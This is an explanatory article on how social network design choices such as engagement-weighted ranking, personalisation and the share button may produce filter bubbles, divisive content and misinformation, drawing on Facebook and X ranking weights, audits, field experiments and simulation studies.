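# Filter Bubbles, Social Bots and Fake News as Unintended Effects of Platform Design

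## The claim that harmless-looking design choices have large effects

Online social networks such as Facebook, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023) let people publish posts and read what others publish. Their designers make ordinary decisions about the order in which posts appear, who may open an account, whether a post shows a public count of its likes, and how many clicks it takes to share a post. Critics trace a good deal of political trouble to these decisions. They blame the ordering of posts for shutting people in with views they already hold, open registration for letting software pose as citizens, and the share button for spreading false news.

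*Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper from a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, claims that "seemingly innocent design decisions" can have highly unexpected consequences. It makes this claim in passing, while arguing for checking civic software with mathematical models before anyone uses it, and the evidence it offers is the existence of debates about filter bubbles, social bots and fake news. This is weak evidence, because people can argue for years about an effect that turns out to be small, so each design choice needs its own examination.

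The workshop was mainly about democracy, and the white paper describes a cycle of distrust. Citizens feel that politicians ignore them. Politicians see polarised opinion, conspiracy theories and abuse on social networks and grow reluctant to involve the public online, which confirms the citizens' suspicion. The main example is the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation whose website drew more than 52,000 active participants. Before it began, twelve member states demanded that it create no legal obligations. It ended with 49 proposals and no clear legislative response, and most participants could only write and endorse comments. The example fits imperfectly, because the twelve governments said they feared interference with established legislative processes, and even a perfectly civil website would have raised that fear. Still, a public body that models its website on a social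 network may reproduce the network's problems.

### Terms

A *feed* is the list of posts a social network shows a user, in an order that the platform or the user chooses. A *chronological feed* shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Most large platforms now use a *ranking algorithm*, a rule that scores posts and decides their order. The score usually depends on predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. *Personalisation* means selecting or ordering content for each user based on data about them. A site can rank content without personalising it, as when it shows every visitor the same list of most-signed petitions.

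A *filter bubble* is the narrowed range of views a person sees when an algorithm selects content based on their past behaviour. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own, whatever the cause. Someone whose friends all vote the same way can be in an echo chamber even with a chronological feed, and no change to a ranking algorithm will get them out of it. Popular accounts often use the two terms interchangeably.

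A *social bot* is an account that poses as a person but is run wholly or partly by software, so an account that openly posts automatic weather warnings does not count. *Misinformation* is any false claim, and *disinformation* is misinformation that somebody spreads knowingly. A seller who invents a fake cure is spreading disinformation, but it is only misinformation when a 
believer passes it on in good faith. *Fake news* is false or fabricated claims presented as news. A *cascade* is the chain of reshares that forms when users share a post and their followers share it again.

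*Affective polarisation* is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement with its policies. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A respondent who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

A *participation tool* is software that citizens use to petition, propose, comment, deliberate or vote on public matters. One example is Decidim, which the city councils of Barcelona and Helsinki have used. The online part of the Conference on the Future of Europe also ran on Decidim.

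In *Rethinking Democracy with Social Media*, the political scientist Helen Margetts thinks that platform design shapes political participation through what people come across, how they share it and what they learn about other people's behaviour. But she calls the effects contestable and under-researched, and notes that the companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. She doubts the single story into which critics tend to join these phenomena, where bots plant false news, people in echo chambers believe it, and people in the middle drift towards one extreme or the other. A weakness in any one of these steps also weakens the whole story. If bots reach few real people, for instance, it matters much less how gullible the people in echo chambers are.

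### Where the filter bubble came from

The worry predates the Facebook feed. In *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) asked whether the power to see only what one wants to see is good for democracy, and he summarised his argument in an essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*. Websites had begun to assemble newscasts from keywords chosen by the reader. Sunstein called the end point "the Daily Me", a term he took from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a package of news with every component picked in advance. He argued that a mixed society needs people to come across material they did not choose, and that it needs experiences most of them share. City newspapers and the evening news had supplied both, much as a public street does. Without them, he expected like-minded people to talk mainly to each other. He pointed to research from over a dozen nations on *group polarisation*,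 the tendency of a group to end a discussion further in the direction it already leaned. This happens, he said, because members hear more arguments for their own side than against it, and because they adjust their positions to be viewed favourably by the others.

A decade later the activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame from the reader to the software. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like, so that each user ends up with a separate universe of information. Pariser saw three differences from a partisan newspaper or channel. Each user is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because Google does not tell users who it takes them to be. And users don't choose to enter it, whereas people do choose to turn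 on Fox News. He based his argument on the business model, in which more relevant content sells more advertising, and on anecdotes, such as one about a friend who got investment news about BP and never learned why.

Sunstein's argument depends only on readers choosing what they like, so it would hold even without ranking algorithms, while Pariser's would not. An audit showing that two people with opposite politics get nearly the same search results is therefore strong evidence against Pariser's argument but little evidence against Sunstein's.

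### What "unintended" can mean

An unintended effect can be foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects but knows that some patients will have them. In a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School, Sunstein said that people sorting themselves into a Daily Me "was not widely anticipated", though he had warned of it in print sixteen years before. Because someone nearly always foresees some of the effects, it matters more whether the people who controlled the design foresaw them, and what they did next.

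Designers sometimes did not foresee the effects of their choices. Before 2009, a Twitter user who wanted to pass on a post had to copy the text, paste it into a new post and type "RT" with the original writer's name. Chris Wetherell led the team that replaced this process with a button. Ten years later, he told BuzzFeed News that copying and pasting had made people look at what they were sharing, at least briefly, and that the team had not expected the consequences of removing that step. He recalled that the question of what people would actually share came up "only two or three times" during the work. His recollection, coloured by a decade of regret, is good evidence of what the team discussed but weak evidence of the button's effects.

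Facebook knew from its own research that its design could have divisive effects. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported for the Wall Street Journal on internal documents, including a 2018 slide that read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." A 2016 presentation attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools, though some of those people might have found the groups anyway. Nobody at Facebook wanted extremist groups to grow. But the staff who proposed remedies warned that these might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth", and executives weakened or blocked many of the proposals. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, said he had been trying to bring discipline and rigour to the vetting of changes, and a spokeswoman said that Facebook was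 "not the same company" as in 2016. More foresight would not have helped much, since the research already existed and the dispute was over what to give up to act on it.

In other cases, outsiders use a feature in a way its makers never planned. Twitter's list of trending topics was meant to show what many people were talking about. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found that operators had been placing chosen phrases on the list since 2015 by having large numbers of fake and hijacked accounts post them together and then hide the traces. These fake trends made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends. Some advertised businesses such as cafés. One was a slogan telling Syrians to get out, which real users then took up and argued over. Twitter acknowledged the attacks in July 2019, but they were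 still going on in February 2021.

That delay blurs the categories, because a company that knows about an effect and leaves the feature alone has started to accept the effect, however innocent the original design. Similarly, Wetherell recalls that when he raised his worries about the retweet with other social media engineers in 2014, one replied that this was not something they needed to think about.

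### What audits, experiments and models can establish

Platforms constantly run experiments on their own users but publish few of them, so most of what outside researchers know about feeds, bots and false news comes from audits, randomised field experiments and formal models.

An *audit* records what a platform shows. Researchers may set up automated accounts with different scripted habits and compare the posts each one receives, or they may collect the feeds of volunteers. If two fresh accounts differ only in what they clicked, a lasting difference between their feeds suggests that the algorithm produced it. An audit does not show what people think of the posts, and scripted accounts do not have friends or lose interest as real users do. Real users' tastes and recommendations also shape each other over time, so a record of one week's feed does not show which came first.

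Auditors also depend on access to data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Pingen (2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), one of the grounds was that X had obstructed researchers seeking public data, and so undermined research into several risks within the EU.

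In a *randomised field experiment*, researchers randomly assign real users to the ordinary version of a platform or an altered one, and later compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them is good evidence that the alteration caused it. Audits and models cannot provide such evidence. Problems arise when readers extend a result from the users studied over several weeks to a whole society over many years. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) object to claims that do this by saying experiments run with Meta, Facebook's owner, "rule out" moderate or large effects on polarisation.

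Their simplest point is that users affect each other. The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that one participant's outcome does not depend on which version another participant received (the stable unit treatment value assumption). This assumption often fails on social networks. Suppose that a new feed makes its users 4 points less hostile to the other party, and that their friends in the comparison group become 3 points less hostile because they read calmer posts. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 1 point. Effects can also accumulate outside the treated group. When Facebook showed American users a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had, it produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

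Short experiments can also miss effects that build up over time. Many studies pay people to leave a platform, or switch off one of its features, for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. When removing a cause doesn't reverse its effect, this is called *hysteresis*. Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers are irritable and heavier two weeks after quitting, so a study that ended then would make smoking look healthy.

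These objections are strong reasons not to treat a null result as proof of harmlessness, but they do not show that the true effect is large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that experiments on individuals probably underestimate effects, but they grant that feedback can also dampen or reverse an effect. Researchers found the 280,000 votes by analysing a randomised experiment with data on who was friends with whom, so the remedy may often be a better experiment. Few outsiders get to run one on a large commercial platform. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, call collaborations with platforms rare, ad hoc and highly selective. They recommend open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build and test a feed without running the whole platform, although Bluesky users may differ from people who don't use it.

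A *formal model* describes users and a platform with explicit rules, whose consequences researchers work out by mathematics or simulation. They can simulate millions of users, or compare the same society with and without a share button, which is impossible in real life. This makes models attractive for spotting problems before a tool is released, which is why the Leiden white paper relies on them. Their weakness is that the results depend on the rules chosen. If simulated users move a little towards every opinion they read, wide exposure tends to produce agreement; if they move away from opinions far from their own, the same exposure can split them into camps. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that such assumptions are often untestable. A model can prove that a design choice can produce a filter bubble or a runaway rumour under stated conditions, but researchers have to observe real users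 to find out whether those conditions hold.

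## How ranking by predicted engagement selects posts

Large social networks hold far more new posts than any user could read, so they have to select which ones to show. On a platform that ranks by engagement, software gathers candidate posts, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines those predictions into a score for each post, and sorts the posts by score. X is the best example to study in detail because it has published much of its code.

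X builds its main feed, For You, each time a user requests it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the steps in the code that X released in August 2026. Some components fetch recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search for posts by strangers, narrowing millions of candidates to a small set. Filters remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts by accounts the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take actions such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, opening its photo, following its author, or reporting it. X describes the model as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, built on its chatbot Grok. X then lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one account cannot fill the feed.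 It also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and spaces out similar posts.

### The engagement score

The score is a sum over all the actions that the model predicts:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The probabilities are forecasts about the user. The weights are the company's decision, and changing them can reverse the order of a feed.

Suppose a user has a 0.10 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of replying to it. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If the company raises the weight of replies to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first, although neither the posts nor the user's habits have changed. The posts tie at 0.13 when the reply weight is 3, and B leads at any higher weight.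 If A is a photo of a friend's new flat and B is a remark about immigration that the user finds outrageous, the new weight moves the feed towards argument, possibly without anyone at the company thinking about politics. The 10-to-1 ratio is realistic, since X's weights in August 2026 were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

Some weights are negative. X gave a predicted report a weight of −234, and some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a note explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. On average, a user is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If the probability of a like is 0.10 and that of a report is 0.0001, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. Reports are so rare that with a smaller weight they would hardly affect the ranking.

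### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the platform would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, because research had linked passive use to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that the company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

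Facebook measured its success with a point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, according to a report carried by the Californian broadcaster KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers more than the thirty points for a comment.

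The change partly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians complained too. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive material was going viral. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated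 the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

Much of this testimony comes from people with a motive to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that posts insults can use the algorithm as an excuse. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, made without a comparison group. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Still, the complaints came from several countries and from organisations with little else in common, and they are consistent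 with the ranking formula. If one comment counts as much as thirty likes, a post that starts an argument will easily outrank one that people enjoy without commenting.

Facebook later changed the formula piece by piece. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that, starting in 2017, Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. It eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's note on their article, this had no effect on engagement.

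Other changes met more resistance. In spring 2020 Facebook began giving posts about civic matters and health less credit for the comments and reshares they were expected to get after being reshared, because early tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, similar to what she had proposed.

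### What X has published

Twitter first published part of its ranking code in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that key parameters and the trained model were missing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* pointed out that negative feedback has a high weight, which lets users improve their feeds by telling the software what they dislike. It added that Twitter had already updated the published weights once.

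According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X published new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. But the early versions contained mostly a demonstration model, and X did not release the weights it actually uses until 13 August. Peter Mick, an X user, lists the current weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, his analysis of the early December release.

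| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | 20 if the two users follow each other |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

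X's new "not interested" weight is a weaker penalty relative to likes, although Mick presents it as a tougher one. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, and X has raised the weight of likes as well. A predicted "not interested" cancelled about 86 equally probable likes in August and cancels about 79 now. The penalty has become tougher relative to the weights for reporting a post or copying its link.

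The December code also labels posts that seem written to get replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Mick thinks this rule is probably active but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. X has written another rule but not turned it on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than seven reposts per hundred likes, a pattern X calls "negativity".

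Outsiders can now see what X rewards, but researchers have to study the feeds themselves to learn which posts benefit. The public version of the code comes with synthetic data and reduced settings, so nobody outside the company can use it to reproduce a real person's feed.

### What the ranking adds to a feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared algorithmic and chronological timelines for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each user, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Comparing two lists for the same person at the same moment largely separates the algorithm's effect from the person's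 choice of whom to follow.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of spread, here within the chronological feed). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets selected by the algorithm expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. After reading the algorithm's selection, users felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

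The algorithm also raised the opposing side's share of political tweets, from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, while the share from the user's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%. On Twitter in 2023, ranking made political feeds angrier and somewhat more mixed, which is hard to reconcile with Pariser's filter bubble.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They gave their reactions immediately after each tweet, so Milli and colleagues cannot tell whether the dislike lasted. The descriptions of the tweets seem sound, since the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it judged the tweets in place of the participants.

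In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking favours what users say they care about. In September and October 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each user's attachment to 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and had a language model judge which values each post expressed. For posts from accounts the user followed, they worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in For You. They compared the resulting order of values with the user's own, using a rank correlation, which is +1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

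The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with users' own values at 0.30, while the values that the algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick posts that suited them less. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the ranking was close to neutral for Republicans.

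To find the reason, Epstein and colleagues examined what users did. Users tended to like posts that matched their values (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), and the tendency was stronger for reposts (0.41 and 0.28). For replies, the figures were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm would learn to show them more such posts, which would draw more replies.

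This explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are thin. The analysis of users' own actions covers 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, there were only about 65. The value of −0.07 is also nearly zero. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, and it measured values, not opinions.

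The party difference may have other causes. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggested that X might simply hold more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more likely to reply to posts they dislike, but declined to speculate further. The same article may have the best evidence for the role of replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies led people to be shown more of it. According to Bier, X gave predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost in July 2026, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He also said that the site no longer favours replies, but the weights X published that August still gave a reply ten times the weight of a like.

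### How posters adapt

Both audits examined which of the existing posts on the platform the algorithm picked. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes which posts exist. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post notice which ones spread, and over time the supply changes for everyone. Clementson starts from two experiments. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election did not measurably shift several political attitudes over three months, while X's ranked feed did shift some opinions. Neither result is much evidence about the supply of posts, because all the participants saw posts from people who had already adapted to ranking.

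Suppose that 30% of politicians' posts were attacks before platforms ranked posts by engagement, and that the share rose to 50% as politicians learned what ranked well. A researcher who then moved some users to a chronological feed would find that about half of the politicians' posts in it were still attacks. The chronological and ranked feeds could look identical even though ranking had made both worse. Milli and colleagues note that some of the anger in their own study's chronological feeds may have come from users who had learned to write for the algorithm, in which case their comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

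The clearest evidence of such learning comes from the Polish and Spanish parties, which told Facebook that they had changed their posts to suit the ranking. On X it happens in public, as when Mick ends his account of the December code with a list of what the algorithm "likes", including how many seconds a reader should stay on a post. X adapts in turn. It gives a copied link forty times the weight a like had in August, and its code now names a check for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask people to copy the link. Adapting posts in this way may be harmless, because a post can get people to copy its link without being angry or false.

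Clementson's article is a commentary, and the evidence from Facebook and X cannot show how much online hostility comes from ranking. Politicians also attack each other where there is no ranking algorithm, and some of the Spanish posts came after the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have angered people anyway. A proper test would have to change the ranking weights for whole communities and compare what their members write.

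### Whether engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking usually argue that it gives people what they want. Economists often trust people's choices (revealed preferences) over their survey answers (stated preferences), because the answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. On this view, someone who asks for serious reporting but spends the evening reading celebrity gossip actually prefers the gossip. Twitter's internal experiments seem to support this argument, since people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

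Milli and colleagues tested the defence by asking users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they had read. Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. These results support the defence for feeds as a whole but weigh against it for political tweets.

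*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So even if people are embarrassed to admit what they enjoy, their enjoyment doesn't fully measure how much they value a service. A company that pursues clicks may be losing customers.

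*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines a similar conflict through interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The study excluded people without this conflict, so it helps to explain the conflict but cannot show how common it is. Participants blamed the algorithm for favouring engagement over quality.

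Platforms also use signals other than engagement to rank posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and that using these predictions in ranking can keep users coming back. Buttons such as "not interested" provide another signal. But users click on posts far more often than they press these buttons or answer surveys, so engagement still counts most in the score. This greater supply of data is a practical reason to rank by engagement, but a weaker justification than the claim that engagement reveals what people want. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that a feed ranked by engagement is not neutral, because it favours some values over others.

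One problem with ranking by stated preferences is that it can remove opposing views from a feed. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them, the feeds became less angry and less partisan. But this happened almost entirely because there were fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common as before. The researchers largely avoided this by putting the less hostile tweet first when a user wanted two tweets equally. They also had few tweets to choose from, since the algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

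## How personalised ranking can narrow what people see

The narrowing that worried Pariser requires a platform to personalise its ranking as well as rank posts by engagement. If everyone gets the same list, an article that conservatives click on rises for liberals too. With personalised ranking, the platform treats each click as a sign of interest and moves the article up for that reader and for similar ones. Readers tend to click on articles that are near the top and that they agree with, so their next list opens with more articles of the same kind. Those articles get more clicks because they are now at the top, while articles from the other side sink to where few people scroll.

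How much the list narrows depends on how strongly readers respond to an item's position and how strongly they prefer their own side. If either tendency were absent, the list would hardly narrow. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies in one experiment and let the feedback loop run in another.

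### A model of the loop

In the model, readers arrive one at a time at a list of ten news articles. Every reader and every article has one of five political positions: extreme left, moderate left, centre, moderate right or extreme right. Each reader clicks on one article and may then like or share it. The chance that a reader clicks on a given article is proportional to two factors multiplied together:

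β^(10 − rank) × C

The rank is 1 at the top of the list and 10 at the bottom. β measures position bias. If β is 1, rank makes no difference, and if it is 1.1, an article gets 10% more clicks than an equally appealing one directly below it. C is the probability that a reader with that political position would pick an article with that political position if rank had no effect.

The model keeps separate popularity counts for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers, and ranks articles for each group by that group's counts. A click adds 1 to the article's count in the reader's group, or 1 + η if the reader also likes or shares the article. The article's counts in the other two groups rise by (1 − λ) times as much. So η is the reward for active engagement, and λ is the degree of personalisation, from 0 (everyone sees the same list) to 1 (each group's list depends only on its own members'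 activity).

With λ = 0 and η = 0, a click followed by a like adds 1 to the article's count in all three groups, the same as a click alone. With λ = 1 and η = 100, it adds 101 in the reader's own group and nothing in the others. Suppose a right-leaning reader clicks on and likes an extreme-right article, and the next three right-leaning readers click on a centrist article without liking it. Under the first settings, the centrist article leads by 3 to 1 in every group. Under the second, the extreme-right article leads by 101 to 3 among right-leaning readers, and the counts in the other two groups do not change.

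The second settings give more influence to people who like a lot of what they read. An extreme reader who likes half of the articles they click on contributes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points per click, while a moderate who likes 35% contributes 36. Because the two share a list, the moderate sees more of what the extreme reader liked.

### What happened with real readers

The first experiment tested whether people behave this way. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans recruited online read about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they stated their position, saw ten articles about a single event in random order, chose one, and reported whether they would like or share it. The estimate of β was 1.09, a mild position bias. Across ten articles, this makes the top one about 2.2 times (1.09⁹) as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one at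 the bottom.

Readers also favoured articles that matched their own position. Extreme readers chose them about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists about twice as often. Readers on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of the articles they opened and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone in between. The extreme readers included many people who called themselves moderate in general but took an extreme position on one of the four topics.

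In the second experiment, with 1,534 people, each click changed the list for later participants. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran 24 separate lists, each with about 253 clicks. Half used λ = 0 and η = 0, and half used λ = 1 and η = 100. The average positions of the articles show how the lists separated:

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
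| Same for everyone, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Without personalisation or rewards for likes, centrist articles rose to the top. With both, extreme-right articles climbed from near the bottom to the top of the right-leaning list. The left-leaning list changed less, and centrist articles stayed slightly above extreme-left ones. Among both left- and right-leaning readers, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

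The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Each combination of topic and settings had only three lists, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. Tests on individual clicks, or on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks, showed that readers chose significantly more extreme articles on every topic except climate change. The gap between what left- and right-leaning readers chose widened on every topic except gender policies. The simulations had predicted much of this variation between topics, so the results are less likely to be due to chance.

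The experiment changed both settings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In the simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between left and right, but nobody tested its effect separately with people. The reward of η = 100 was also the highest that the researchers simulated.

The experiment was also artificial in that participants had to pick one political article from ten, whereas on a real network they could scroll past them all. The software used the position each person had just stated, which a platform would have to infer. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which also reward comments, and they interpret Facebook's 2018 ranking change as a move towards higher values of both settings. The effect could equally be weaker, because most of what people see in a feed is not political.

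### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

On a real network, readers first choose whom to follow, which limits what the algorithm can show them. The algorithm then ranks that material, and readers choose what to click. A narrow range of news could therefore come from a reader's friends, the algorithm or the reader's own clicks.

Facebook's researchers compared these stages in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015). They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and the political and world news shared between July 2014 and January 2015. An article counted as opposing if people on the other side were its main sharers. A summary for general readers, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of opposing articles at each stage:

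| News articles | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends made by far the largest difference for liberals, and ranking removed only about one percentage point for either side. The paper concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. That is clearly true for conservatives, who were 17% less likely to click on an opposing article than on an agreeable one, while ranking made them 5% less likely to see it. For liberals, the figures were 6% for clicks and 8% for ranking, so the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than their clicks. (These click figures take into account that readers click less on articles further down the feed.)

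All three authors worked for Facebook during the study, and only 9% of American users stated their politics on their profiles. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, so the influence of friends cannot be put down to personal choice alone. If these recommendations steer people towards others like them, the algorithm has narrowed the range of posts before the feed ranks anything.

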